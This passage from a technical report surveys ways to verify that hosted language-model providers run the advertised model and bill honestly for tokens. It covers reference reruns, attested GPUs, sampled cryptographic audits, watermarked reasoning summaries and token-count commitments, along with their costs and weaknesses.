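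To see what a dishonest provider could hide, the researchers gave an attacker full knowledge of the model and the tolerances. The attacker added small errors throughout the computation to make Qwen3-8B choose a different next token. The attack succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts under the theoretical limits based on independent errors, depending on how improbable the target token was. All 1,250 attempts failed under the empirical tolerances, even when the researchers tripled them again. There were no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, in which case a provider would face 3,000 unjustified disputes per million checked replies.

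These results come from 32-bit arithmetic, whereas hosts commonly serve models at 16 bits or fewer. The 16-bit format BF16 rounds 65,536 times as coarsely as 32-bit floating point, so its tolerances would probably have to be much wider, and the experiments do not show whether the attacks would still fail. The reported slowdown of 0.3% is measured against other 32-bit runs, so it leaves out any slowdown from moving from 16 bits to 32.

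Near-ties between tokens also give a provider some freedom to choose the output. At the 103rd token of the Feynman reply, an honest server could produce either version of the birthplace, so a provider that preferred one could choose it every time. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a rule for choosing between nearly tied tokens. This would remove most of that freedom, but the rule needs a threshold for what counts as nearly tied. If the threshold is a gap of 0.01, one honest machine may compute a gap of 0.0099 and another 0.0101, and only the first would apply the rule.

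An honest provider loses little speed under this approach, but it can face a dispute after installing a new GPU or kernel that the tolerances do not cover. Somebody also has to be able to rerun the model, and Yao and colleagues suggest that authorised verifiers could do this when the weights are secret. In the tests, settling a dispute required the challenger to do computation equivalent to 0.39 to 1.24 further passes through the model.

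### Attesting the program instead

With attested hardware, two servers can give different replies to the same prompt and both pass, because the auditor doesn't compare outputs. So the provider can batch requests freely and keep its fastest kernels.

What a dishonest provider could hide depends on how well someone has reviewed the program and on who controls the machine. An honest provider loses some choice of hardware, and its customers may wait slightly longer for a reply to begin. With 64 simultaneous requests, Cai and colleagues found that the time to the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds, a larger percentage change than the drop in throughput.

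### Which answer suits which deviation

Tolerance is the best choice for detecting a different model or 4-bit weights. In TopLoc's tests, substitutes differed enough from honest runs that an auditor could allow generously for rounding and still catch them. It would be hard to justify asking the provider to slow its service by a third or more to detect such a large difference.

Undisclosed 8-bit weights can be hard to distinguish from honest variation, because their effect can be as small as the effect of using an older GPU. For an open-weight model, the most convincing evidence would be an exact comparison on deterministic kernels, with the hardware and software fixed in advance. If the provider is willing to advertise a quantized model, it can serve an integer version and avoid the dispute over rounding. Attestation is more practical when the weights are secret, provided an independent company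 controls the machines.

The choice between an exact and a tolerant comparison matters little for detecting inflated counts of hidden tokens, because rounding does not affect the arithmetic of a bill. To check the count, the auditor first needs an attested counter or access to the hidden text.

Accidental faults are another reason to allow a tolerance. If a compiler bug corrupts the choice of token, as happened at Anthropic in 2025, an auditor who reruns the same deterministic software may reproduce the bug and see a perfect match. Rerunning the request on independently written software is more likely to reveal the fault, but the two programs will round differently, so the auditor has to allow a tolerance.

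## Whether checking a random sample is enough

A full cryptographic proof takes dozens of times as much computation as the reply it covers, and exact comparison needs slower kernels. Guo and colleagues argue that an auditor can avoid both problems by demanding evidence for only a few randomly chosen replies. A provider that cheats to save money has to cheat often, because computing a single reply at 8-bit precision saves almost nothing, so even a small sample should include some altered replies. They give their own system, IMMACULATE, three passes on this basis.

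### Commit first, audit afterwards

The provider must not learn which replies the auditor will check until it can no longer change the evidence. IMMACULATE therefore works in this order:

1. Before the service opens, the provider publishes a commitment to the model at full precision.
2. For every request, the provider runs the model at the advertised precision and records the logits behind each discrete choice. These choices are the next token and, in a mixture-of-experts model, the experts that process it. The provider returns the reply, the token count and a commitment to the logits.
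3. The auditor, who has behaved like any other customer until now, reveals itself and asks for a proof.
4. The provider reruns the request on the full-precision model, making the same discrete choices. It proves that its choices followed from the logged logits, that the reply and token count followed from its choices, and how far the logged logits are from the full-precision ones.

If a provider knew before step 2 that a request would be audited, it could run the genuine model for that request. By step 3, it has already committed to the logits of whichever model it ran.

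The log takes about 1 kilobyte per token even for the largest open-weight models, and the provider can delete it if nobody asks for an audit within a set period. The auditor sees only the distances, so the weights and any hidden reasoning stay secret.

Step 4 also covers hidden tokens, which Sable and FlashProve do not. If the provider pads the count with invented tokens, it has to log logits for them, and those logits should differ from the full-precision model's. Guo and colleagues prove that token overreporting is a special case of model substitution in their formal model, but they did not test this experimentally.

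### The logit distance distribution

At each step, the proof compares the next-token probabilities from the logged logits with those from the full-precision model. Guo and colleagues mainly use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the full-precision model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and the log gives 0.70 and 0.30, the distance is (0.03 + 0.03)/2 = 0.03. The distances over many steps form the logit distance distribution.

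Honest 16-bit rounding produces mostly tiny distances. An 8-bit copy produces more large ones, and a different model produces more still. The auditor therefore looks at how often the distance is large. For a reply with *T* steps, let

*p*(*t*₁) = (number of steps with a distance above *t*₁) / *T*.

The auditor flags the reply if *p*(*t*₁) > *t*₂. For example, with *t*₁ = 0.1 and *t*₂ = 2%, a 200-step reply with six distances above 0.1 has *p* = 3% and is flagged.

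To set the thresholds, the provider uses a trusted execution environment to run an agreed set of prompts through both its real model and the quantized version it promises not to use. For each *t*₁, the auditor finds the largest *t*₂ that still flags more than 5% of the quantized replies, then picks the pair with the lowest estimated false-positive rate. The auditor accepts a low detection rate to keep false accusations very rare.

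Storing a logit for every token in the vocabulary would take too much space, so the provider can log only which *K* tokens had the highest logits, where *K* is typically 20. The distance is then the smallest total change to the full-precision logits that would make those tokens the *K* highest. Suppose *K* is 1 and the full-precision logits are 5, 4.9 and 1. If the provider logged the second token as the highest, the distance is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it logged the third, the distance is 4.

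### Detection rates and the number of audits

Guo and colleagues tested four models on 1,500 questions from three sets, covering school mathematics and general knowledge. The last column gives the range across the three sets.

| Claimed model | What the provider ran | Steps with a distance above 0.1 | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | the same, 16-bit | 0.017% | none |
| | the same, 8-bit | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
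| | Llama-3-8B | 11% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | the same, 16-bit | 0.17% | none |
| | the same, 8-bit | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 28% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | the same, 16-bit | 0.074% | none |
| | the same, 8-bit | 5.5% | 2.0–5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | the same, 16-bit | 0.0066% | none |
| | the same, 8-bit | 1.6% | 3.0–10.3% |

Recording and committing to the logits reduced the provider's throughput by 0.3% for the two dense models and by about 1% for the two mixture-of-experts models.

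A detection rate of 1.3% sounds useless, but the auditor can repeat the check. Suppose the provider alters 10% of its replies and the test detects 1% of altered ones. Each audit then exposes the provider with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. To have at most a 5% chance of missing it every time, the auditor needs

*N* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 audits.

At 42%, the lowest rate measured for complete substitution, about 70 audits are enough. This number doesn't depend on how many requests the provider serves, so a very large service can spread the auditing work over billions of replies.

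The figure of 3,000 applies only if one flagged reply is enough to reject the provider. Guo and colleagues would audit 3,000 requests a day and reject the provider only if at least four are flagged. They claim a false-positive rate of at most one in 100,000 per reply. At that rate, rejecting on a single flag would wrongly reject an honest provider about once a month, while requiring four flags would do so with a probability below one in ten million on any day. But the provider in the example produces only three flags a day on average, so it has about a 35% chance of being rejected each day. Reaching 95% would take a week, or 21,000 audits. An auditor who added up the flags over several days instead of restarting the count each day would need about 7,750.

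### How far to trust the guarantee

The false-positive rate of one in 100,000 is an extrapolation. The four models produced at most 6,000 honest replies in total, and the test flagged none. That rules out only rates above about 0.05%, which is 50 times the claimed rate. Guo and colleagues got their figure by fitting a curve to the largest values from honest replies and extending it. This is a standard method for rare events, and it works if the tail of the distribution keeps the same shape beyond the observed values. If the true rate were 0.05%, an honest provider would get four flags on about 7% of days, or twice a month. All the tests used one type of GPU, so a provider with a mixture of hardware might have a higher rate.

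The 10% assumption matters less for a provider that only wants to save money. If it alters 1% of replies instead, the auditor needs about 30,000 audits, but the provider keeps only a hundredth of the possible savings. The number of audits needed grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the share of replies altered, whereas for tests that compare average outputs it grows in proportion to 1/α². Audits that rely on the assumption give little protection against targeted cheating. A provider that served an 8-bit copy only to customers in one country, or only for long documents, would go undetected if the auditor never sent requests of that kind.

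Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider can't tell auditors from customers. Auditors may find it hard to stay hidden, because they reveal themselves after every check. The provider could learn which accounts, payment cards and styles of prompt belong to auditors, so they would have to keep changing them.

A provider might log fabricated logits instead of the ones it computed. Guo and colleagues prove that this can't help a rational provider. They argue that if some low-compute procedure could produce logits closer to the claimed model's, the provider would already be using it as its model. But the proof doesn't show how close such a procedure could get. The experiments cover FP8 copies and smaller models from the same family, and a provider that kept its most sensitive layers at 16 bits might be harder to detect.

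The largest caveat is that the prototype Guo and colleagues built generates no cryptographic proof. It reruns the model in 32-bit arithmetic inside an Intel TDX machine and relies on the hardware to attest the result. A provider that has extracted a signing key could forge that result. The design still has an advantage over attesting the whole service, because the provider needs only a few Intel machines for audits and can keep its usual accelerators for everything else. It could also rent the Intel machines from an independent cloud company.

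A real cryptographic proof would fit the same design, but existing systems prove inference on integer versions of models. The output of Sable's integer model differs from that of the 16-bit original so often that the model seems too inaccurate to serve as a reference for telling 8-bit weights from 16-bit ones.

The rerun inside the TDX machine takes 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary GPU inference. Guo and colleagues call this negligible because they expect an auditor to check fewer than one request in 100,000. At 3,000 audits a day, the service would need to handle more than 300 million requests a day to stay below that rate. If it handled one million, the same audits would take more running time than all of the day's inference, unless the auditor spread them over several months.

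### Sampling parts of one computation

An auditor can also save work by checking only part of each computation. *Seal, Then Sample* divides the model into chunks, most of them about half a layer long, which gives 163 chunks for Llama-2-70B. The provider first commits to the values that pass between all the chunks, which the paper calls sealing. A random draw then decides which chunks the provider must prove. It must always prove the two chunks connected to the prompt and the answer, so it cannot attach a valid proof to a different reply.

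If *b* of the *M* other chunks are false and the auditor samples *s* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(*M* − *b*, *s*) / C(*M*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. In the only run with the 70-billion-weight model, *M* was 161 and *s* was 3. The chance of catching a single false chunk was therefore 3/161, or 1.9%, and an auditor would need 160 independent audits to catch it with 95% probability. If half the chunks were false, the same sample would catch the provider 87% of the time.

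The number of false chunks depends on why the provider cheats. To save a lot of computation, it has to skip or replace many chunks. A provider that wants to change one answer can compute most of the model honestly and alter the values at a single boundary. According to the paper, this makes only two chunks false and saves very little computation. The sample of three chunks would catch this change 3.7% of the time.

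The sample also has to be drawn using randomness that the provider does not control. Sable can rely on challenges that the provider computes by hashing, but a sampled check cannot safely do so because it often lets a false computation pass. The provider could alter a value, see which chunks the hash selects, and try again until the sample misses the fault. In a GPT-2 test where the sample should have caught the fault 65% of the time, this took three attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each. The auditor therefore has to supply a random number after the provider has sealed its values, or use a public source of randomness. The provider must also be unable to register several sealed versions of the same request and choose among them later.

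The 70-billion-weight run shows that the method is possible at that size, but not that it is practical. Running the integer model on a CPU took 13.5 hours for a context of only eight tokens, and sealing the chunks and proving five of them took another 21 minutes. Proving only some of the chunks also saves less time than you might expect. With the smaller TinyLlama, proving five sampled chunks and the two fixed ones took 22% of the time needed for all 47, and gave an 11% chance of catching one false chunk.

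The prototype does not hide the weights, and it uses test parameters that would let whoever generated them forge proofs. Its integer version of TinyLlama agrees with the floating-point model on the most probable token at about 85% of positions, and nobody has measured the agreement for the 70-billion-weight model. The work comes from TrueOpen, which intends to use the protocol in its own inference network.

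Proving every chunk still leaves one gap, because the normalization checks accept a range of results. The paper cites a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations, each within the tolerance for its layer, together steer a network's final output. Nobody has shown whether the range these checks allow is wide enough to change a token.

### Following one path through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, a March 2026 paper, checks much less. The provider commits to every activation in the computation. The auditor then picks a random value in the output layer and asks for the activations and weights that produced it. Each activation should satisfy

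*a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ),

where the *a*ᵢ are the activations that feed into it, the *w*ᵢⱼ are the committed weights and φ is a fixed function. If the inputs are 4 and 1, the weights are 0.5 and −1, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the result should be 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. The auditor picks one of the inputs at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the prompt.

The researchers follow a whole path because checking isolated values did not work well. Similar models behave almost identically in their early layers and diverge in the later ones, so a similar model could easily pass a check at a random point. In a comparison between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, the average discrepancy rose from about 0.01 in the early layers to 0.27 in the last.

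The path test took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations of Llama-2-7B, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's computation on the same machine. The auditor's check in the path test took 12 milliseconds, and the evidence was about 3.4 megabytes. The path test is much faster but gives a weaker guarantee, because it checks only a tiny fraction of the steps, while zkLLM proves all of them.

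The formal argument covers only a provider that honestly commits to a substitute model's activations. The researchers also tried to forge activations for Llama-2-7B with gradient descent, which adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. None of the roughly 3.5 million paths they tried came close to passing. These results are encouraging, but they cover only a few specific attacks.

The guarantee is very weak against an arbitrary attack. A provider can change one activation in a layer and compute everything after it honestly, so only one local check fails. If the layer has *N* activations, a single random path finds the fault with probability at most 1/*N*. Llama-2-7B has a width of 4,096, which makes that probability 0.02%. The auditor would need to check about 12,000 paths to have a 95% chance of finding the fault. The researchers describe full soundness for language models as an open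 problem. They also leave quantized models to future work, because a provider might hide changes within the rounding errors. Every check reveals some of the model's weights, so the method does not suit closed models.

### Hiding the test inside an encrypted prompt

IMMACULATE and the two partial checks rely on the provider committing before it learns what the auditor will examine. The method in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) instead has the customer hide the test in the prompt. It applies when the provider runs the model on a prompt it cannot read, for example because the customer encrypted it.

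The customer inserts three test tokens at random positions and sets the attention mask, which controls which tokens can influence each other, so that the test tokens don't affect the real prompt. A trusted party has already computed the correct logits for many sequences of test tokens. If the provider's logits for the test tokens match those, the provider probably ran the right model.

Honest runs of the same model at different batch sizes differed by at most 10.9, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between logits. An 8-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B differed by at least 3,499, and a single step of fine-tuning on one example changed the logits by at least 471. Three tokens are enough to detect quantization on these small models, whereas IMMACULATE requires thousands of audits to detect quantization.

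However, the provider can save work by processing only some of the tokens. If it skips one token at random from a 100-token prompt with three test tokens, it passes 97% of the time but saves almost no work. If it skips half, it passes about one time in eight. Pal and colleagues therefore advise against using this version alone with privacy methods that let the provider see where each token is.

Their second version adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the real tokens. A small trained program tries to identify the pattern from the model's output at every position, so a provider that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing the pattern. The program is about 99% accurate on honest output. If that rate applies to each position and the errors are independent, an honest provider would pass at all 128 positions of a prompt only 28% of the time. The customer could tolerate a few mismatches,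 but then the provider could skip a few tokens.

The privacy method adds most of the delay. Pal and colleagues used secure multi-party computation, in which two servers each hold a random-looking share of every number. To share the number 5, for example, one server gets 12 and the other −7. Their method took 38 minutes to generate 100 tokens with Llama-2-7B, compared with ten hours for zkLLM. Sable is now far faster than either, even with a much larger model.

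The two servers must not collude, because together they could reconstruct the prompt and find the test tokens. If one company runs both, the method offers no protection against that company. Homomorphic encryption needs only one server but is even slower. The method also assumes public weights. It best suits a customer who already pays for private inference, since the test tokens then add very little work.

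### Deterring cheating and certifying one answer

Sampling is well suited to deterrence. Suppose a provider gains *g* by altering a reply, the auditor checks it with probability *a*, the check detects the change with probability *p*, and the provider then loses *F*. As *Seal, Then Sample* points out, cheating is unprofitable on average only if *apF* > *g*. If an auditor using IMMACULATE checks one reply in 100,000 and detects 1% of the altered replies it checks, *F* must exceed ten million times *g*. If computing a reply at 8-bit precision saves a tenth of a cent, the provider must lose more than $10,000 per detection. A large company could easily lose that much business after a public finding, but an anonymous reseller might not.

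The calculation is little reassurance to a customer who depends on one particular reply. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that an 8-bit copy wrote a medical summary, and you have the summary audited. If the test detects 1.3% of 8-bit replies, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.9%. If you instead suspect a smaller model, which the test detects 96% of the time, a pass lowers the chance from 10% to 0.4%.

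The auditor could probably learn more from a single reply by using looser thresholds. At the rates measured for Llama-3-70B, a 500-token reply would average 0.085 steps with a distance above 0.1 if the provider used 16 bits, and 8.5 if it used 8 bits. Looser thresholds should therefore detect many more 8-bit replies, but also cause more false alarms. Guo and colleagues varied the target detection rate only between 2% and 7%, so their results do not show how well this would work.

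With partial proofs, a customer can ask the provider to prove all the remaining chunks against its existing commitments. This took 21 minutes for TinyLlama, and it would expose even a single false chunk that the first sample had missed. The provider needs its record of the computation to produce these proofs, so the customer has to ask before the provider deletes it.

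## What each method asks of the provider

Every audit except an output-only test needs some cooperation from the provider. The provider may only have to add a field to its API's replies, or it may have to install a new set of accelerators. The size of the change largely determines whether a provider will agree. Guo and colleagues record these differences in a single yes-or-no column for infrastructure agnosticism.

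### Accelerators that can attest

*Supported Platforms*, a page in Nvidia's documentation for protected software containers, lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 as supported. Nvidia says that on servers built around the B200 or the newer B300, confidential mode can cover up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink between them. According to a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the small DGX Spark computer does not support the mode, although it also uses a Blackwell chip.

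With these containers, the provider must put every GPU in a server into confidential mode and assign them all to one virtual machine. It can't reserve just one of a server's eight GPUs for audited customers, so even a small trial takes up the whole server. The software may well run without code changes, as it should for any model according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, but in Asad and Grunseid's tests an unpatched server lost over a third of its throughput.

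Support is less settled for the largest machines, which connect 72 GPUs in a rack. A list by Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, still marked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin racks as "expected" on 21 October 2026. Nvidia announced support for existing Grace Blackwell systems that day, but the tenant must build and secure the host operating system and everything above it, which would give an auditor more code to review. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin rack encrypts every link among its GPUs and processors. According to the description of an Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system is a challenge.

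AMD is adding similar features. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* lists a trusted execution environment among the security features of the MI455X accelerator, which AMD launched in July 2026. AMD has also developed a way for a confidential virtual machine to check a device's identity and configuration before trusting it. An AMD GPU could then fill the same role in an attestation as an Nvidia GPU does now. But auditors can't use these features until a provider offers a service that uses them.

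A provider that runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Inferentia, or Huawei's Ascend chips cannot use a report signed by an Nvidia GPU. It would need equivalent evidence from each chip's maker, and the auditor would need separate certificates and expected measurements for each chip.

Confidential CPUs are a fallback for small models. Chrapek and colleagues found that only Intel's and AMD's confidential CPUs are widely available from large cloud companies. In their tests, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 was too large for the memory attached to one processor, and running it on two took longer than their target of 200 milliseconds per token. Intel's protection also slowed inference on two processors by 12 to 24%, a larger slowdown than on one.

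### Renting attested machines

Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* describes two options: H100 GPUs with Intel's TDX, and the RTX PRO 6000 with AMD's SEV. SEV is older than SEV-SNP and lacks its protection against memory tampering, which matters for an audit. Google Cloud announced the general release of the first option in *From clicks to clusters*, and its *Release notes* (2026) date that of the second to 7 August 2026.

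Both released machine types have a single GPU, so neither can hold a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits. According to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, the machines cannot be joined into clusters, and the H100 machines cannot be reserved. Google rents the H100 machines only through flex-start or on a spot basis, which lets it take them back at short notice. This would be awkward for a host that needs steady capacity.

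Microsoft's Azure also rents confidential H100 machines. Customers who would rather buy inference than rent machines can use Tinfoil or Phala and check the attestations, but these companies can serve a closed model only if its developer gives them the weights. Guo and colleagues are still fair to give a failing mark for infrastructure agnosticism.

### Ordinary chips, a different model

Cryptographic proofs work on any chip and don't need a confidential mode. However, Solberg and Anthropic measured their systems on Nvidia GPUs, and a provider with TPUs would probably have to rewrite much of the software to get similar speeds.

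Proofs make a larger demand on the provider, which must serve the integer version of the model. A company that has spent years tuning its floating-point software may find this harder to accept than renting different GPUs. Guo and colleagues' passing grade for proofs is therefore right for the hardware but too generous for the model and software that run on it.

### What the interface returns

Reference runs ask for much less. Token-DiFR needs a shared seed, TopLoc needs about 8 bytes per token, and a simple comparison of probabilities needs only a field that many APIs already had in March 2025, when Cai and colleagues surveyed them:

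| Log probabilities returned at each step | Services, March 2025 |
|---|---|
| 20 most probable tokens | DeepSeek, OpenAI |
| 5 most probable tokens | Anyscale, Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI |
| One token | Together AI, Cohere |
| None | Amazon Bedrock, Nebius AI, Mistral, Anthropic |

Services change their interfaces, so an auditor should check the current documentation before relying on any row.

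OpenAI returned 20 log probabilities for closed models, but outsiders can't rerun those models, so an auditor can only compare today's log probabilities with earlier ones from the same API. Bedrock and Nebius returned no log probabilities for the open-weight models they hosted, although an auditor could do a reference run of those models.

Cai and colleagues note that an auditor with log probabilities for the whole vocabulary could work out the width of the model's internal layers and use it to check the model's identity. A competitor could work out the width the same way, so providers have a reason to withhold these log probabilities.

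### Committing to part of the internal state

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) proposes a disclosure that reveals more than log probabilities but less than the full activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The provider records the 32 strongest features at each token, hashes them into a Merkle tree together with hashes of the prompt and reply, and sends the root with the reply. The auditor chooses which tokens to inspect only after the provider has sent the root.

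Liu criticizes SVIP for requiring evidence only after the provider has answered. A provider could serve customers from a cheap model and send only the auditor's query to the genuine one. In a matched comparison, all 11 substitute models passed an SVIP-style check this way.

The auditor scores the features against a public library of 96 probes. For each feature, a probe records the strength *μ* that the genuine model normally gives it and the spread *σ* across honest hardware and software. The score is the average of |*f* − *μ*|/*σ*, where *f* is the committed strength. If *μ* is 4 and *σ* is 0.5, a committed strength of 4.3 contributes a term of 0.6, while a missing feature counts as 0 and contributes a term of 8. The auditor rejects the session if the score exceeds about 1.5 for Qwen3-1.7B or about 1.1 for two Gemma models.

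All 17 substitutes failed, including some that Liu had trained to imitate the genuine features. The closest scored 2.8 times the threshold. The false-positive rate is less certain, because Liu set the threshold for Qwen3-1.7B at the highest score among 112 honest runs. None of those runs could fail, and the true rate could be as high as 2.6%. Liu tested different or retrained models as substitutes, but not 8-bit copies. The extra work added at most 2.1% to the running time with 32 requests at once, but 18.5% with a single request.

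The design shares TopLoc's main weakness: a provider can generate a reply with a model that needs less compute, then run the finished reply through the genuine model and commit to the real features that model produces. In Liu's set-up this took 97% as long as honest service, so the provider would save little, but Liu does not claim that the figure holds elsewhere. A provider serving a large model would probably save more.

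The auditor needs the probe library but not the weights, so a developer could in principle offer this check for a closed model. The auditor would then have to trust that the library describes the model the developer advertises.

### Linking secret weights to a name

With closed models, every method needs someone to link the committed weights to the model name in the catalogue. Cai and colleagues list a way to distribute or verify model hashes as one requirement for attestation.

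If a cloud company hosts another firm's closed model, the developer could sign a statement linking a root hash to a specific version of the model. The auditor would compare that hash with the one in the attestation, and the host could not swap the model without the developer's help. If the developer is also the provider, its signature gives the auditor no independent evidence of which version the hash belongs to.

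An independent evaluator could test the committed weights by running a benchmark inside an attested machine that loads only weights matching the root, then publishing the root with the score. Customers could then confirm that the model they are using is the one that was tested, though they would still not know how the developer built it. A model whose weights are mostly zeros should score badly. The evaluator would have to repeat the test for each release.

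Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, also rely on a trusted auditor who has access to the genuine models before the service opens. Their method, SUMMARK, uses the short summaries of hidden reasoning that services such as OpenAI's and Google's can return with an answer:

1. For each model, the auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary. The sets for any two models overlap by at most 30%.
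2. The auditor trains an adapter, a small add-on that makes the model use its chosen tokens more often.
3. The provider switches the adapter on only when the model writes a summary, so the answer itself carries no mark.
4. The auditor counts the chosen tokens in a summary and compares the count with what is normal for the claimed model.

If genuine 200-token summaries contain an average of 110 chosen tokens, with a standard deviation of 8, then a summary with 70 is five standard deviations below the mean.

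At a false-positive rate of 1%, SUMMARK detected 99.9% of model substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on code. For the hardest pair of models, it detected 87.4% on general questions. The tests used four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. SUMMARK also flagged 8-bit copies of three of the models at least 91.6% of the time, but the rate for the smallest model was between 3.6% and 44.5%, depending on the subject.

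A determined provider can weaken the mark. Rewriting the summaries bilingually cut the average detection rate on mathematics to 79%. When the researchers trained a substitute model on genuine summaries, the test accepted up to 62.9% of its forgeries.

Even without an attack, SUMMARK checks only which model wrote the summary. A provider could use a cheap model for the reasoning and the answer, and the genuine model only for a few sentences of summary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot establish where the answer came from if the provider produces the answer and summary separately. The provider must also use an adapter without being able to copy it, so the auditor would have to host the adapter or keep it in a protected environment.

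### Counting tokens the customer cannot see

SUMMARK does not count hidden tokens, which often make up most of the bill. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *CoIn* that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. They cite one run of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI reasoning test that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772.

Even visible text can be split into different numbers of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report the same word as "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens.

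Requiring the provider to publish the probability of each token also helps here, because customers can then object to an implausible split. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works, but a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. With a small Llama model at a high temperature, a provider using a simple search could overcharge by up to 11.2%. Under a stricter rule about which tokens count as plausible, the figure fell to 0.28%.

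The researchers prefer to remove the incentive to misreport how text is split into tokens. If two splits of the same text have different prices, a profit-seeking provider will report the more expensive one, so the price has to depend on the text alone. When the bill is a sum of token prices, this is possible only if each token's price is the sum of its characters' prices. The simplest scheme charges the same for every character. At $10 per million tokens and an average of four characters per token, the equivalent price is $2.50 per million characters. The provider keeps its average margin but earns less on text that needs many short tokens.

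If a provider charges by the character, customers can check the bill only for text they can see. The provider can overstate the number of characters in hidden reasoning as easily as the number of tokens.

CoIn addresses hidden reasoning by having the provider commit to it:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks. Using a model that the auditor chooses, it converts each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
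2. It joins each token's embedding to its block's, hashes the result and builds a Merkle tree with a leaf for every token. The auditor, a trusted third party, receives the root.
3. If a customer doubts the bill, the auditor asks for the embeddings of some tokens, by default a tenth of those in each selected block, and checks them against the root.
4. Two small classifiers judge whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer.

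The tree stops a provider from simply overstating the token count on the bill. But Sun and colleagues concede that it can't stop a provider from adding invented tokens before building the tree, so the classifiers have to detect those. In the tests, CoIn caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake. Five independent audits at the 40.1% rate would catch the provider about 92% of the time, if its forgeries resembled the ones in the tests.

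A better forgery would lower the rate, and the provider supplies all the evidence. *Token Inflation* concludes that a plausible meaning cannot prove that the model generated a block, and that a reliable count needs attestation, a cryptographic proof or re-execution by a third party. Each of these has its own conditions:

| Method | Can it expose a false count of hidden tokens? |
|---|---|
| Attested hardware | Yes, if reviewed software counts the tokens and signs the total, and the provider can't extract the signing key |
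| Cryptographic proof | In principle, but Sable and FlashProve do not cover hidden text |
| IMMACULATE's sampled audit | By design, but nobody has tested it on false counts |
| Reference run with a shared seed | Yes, if the auditor has the weights and can read the reasoning |
| CoIn | Only when its classifiers recognise the invented tokens |
| Output-only tests of model identity | No |

For a closed model with secret reasoning, an attested counter looks the most practical. IMMACULATE's prototype depends on attested hardware as well.

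### Honest counts of padded replies

A provider can overcharge even when the model and the token count are both correct. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines services that secretly make the advertised model write longer replies. The model generates every token counted, so auditing the count would reveal no error. Charging by the character wouldn't help, because the text itself is longer.

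One test sends each of 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with an addition that should lengthen the reply. An honest service writes much more when the addition is included. The addition makes less difference if the service is stretching its replies, because the model is already unlikely to stop early. The auditor needs neither a copy of the model nor a record of earlier replies.

Chen and colleagues tried the test on four open-weight models while varying the share of padded replies from none to all. It raised an alarm 85.1% of the time on average across that range, or 94.4% with 50 questions. The false alarm rate averaged under 2%, but reached 7.3% for Qwen3-32B with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant.

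The test then flagged 7 of 15 commercial services that offered OpenAI models. Chen and colleagues say this does not prove deliberate padding. All four services that advertised GPT-4o mini scored zero, while the seven flagged services all advertised newer models from the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 series, which may respond less to the addition even without padding. Six of the seven scored exactly at the threshold. Running the same questions through OpenAI's own API would help distinguish padding from a trait of the model.

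A provider suspected of padding its replies could respond by disclosing or attesting its generation settings, including any hidden instructions. Otherwise, a customer can cap the length of replies or the total bill, which limits the loss but doesn't reveal whether the replies are padded.

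## What it costs to audit one service under each method

This section compares the methods' costs in dollars for a service that answers one million requests a day, each with 4,096 tokens across the prompt and reply. The totals below are rough estimates calculated for this report from published timings and prices.

### The service and its GPUs

Suppose the provider serves Qwen2.5-32B, and each request has a 4,080-token prompt and a 16-token reply, as when a customer sends a long document and asks which category it belongs to. Solberg timed requests of this size on the serving engine for Sable's integer model, which took 1.86 seconds per request on one RTX PRO 6000. At that rate, a million requests take 517 GPU-hours, or about 22 GPUs running for a day.

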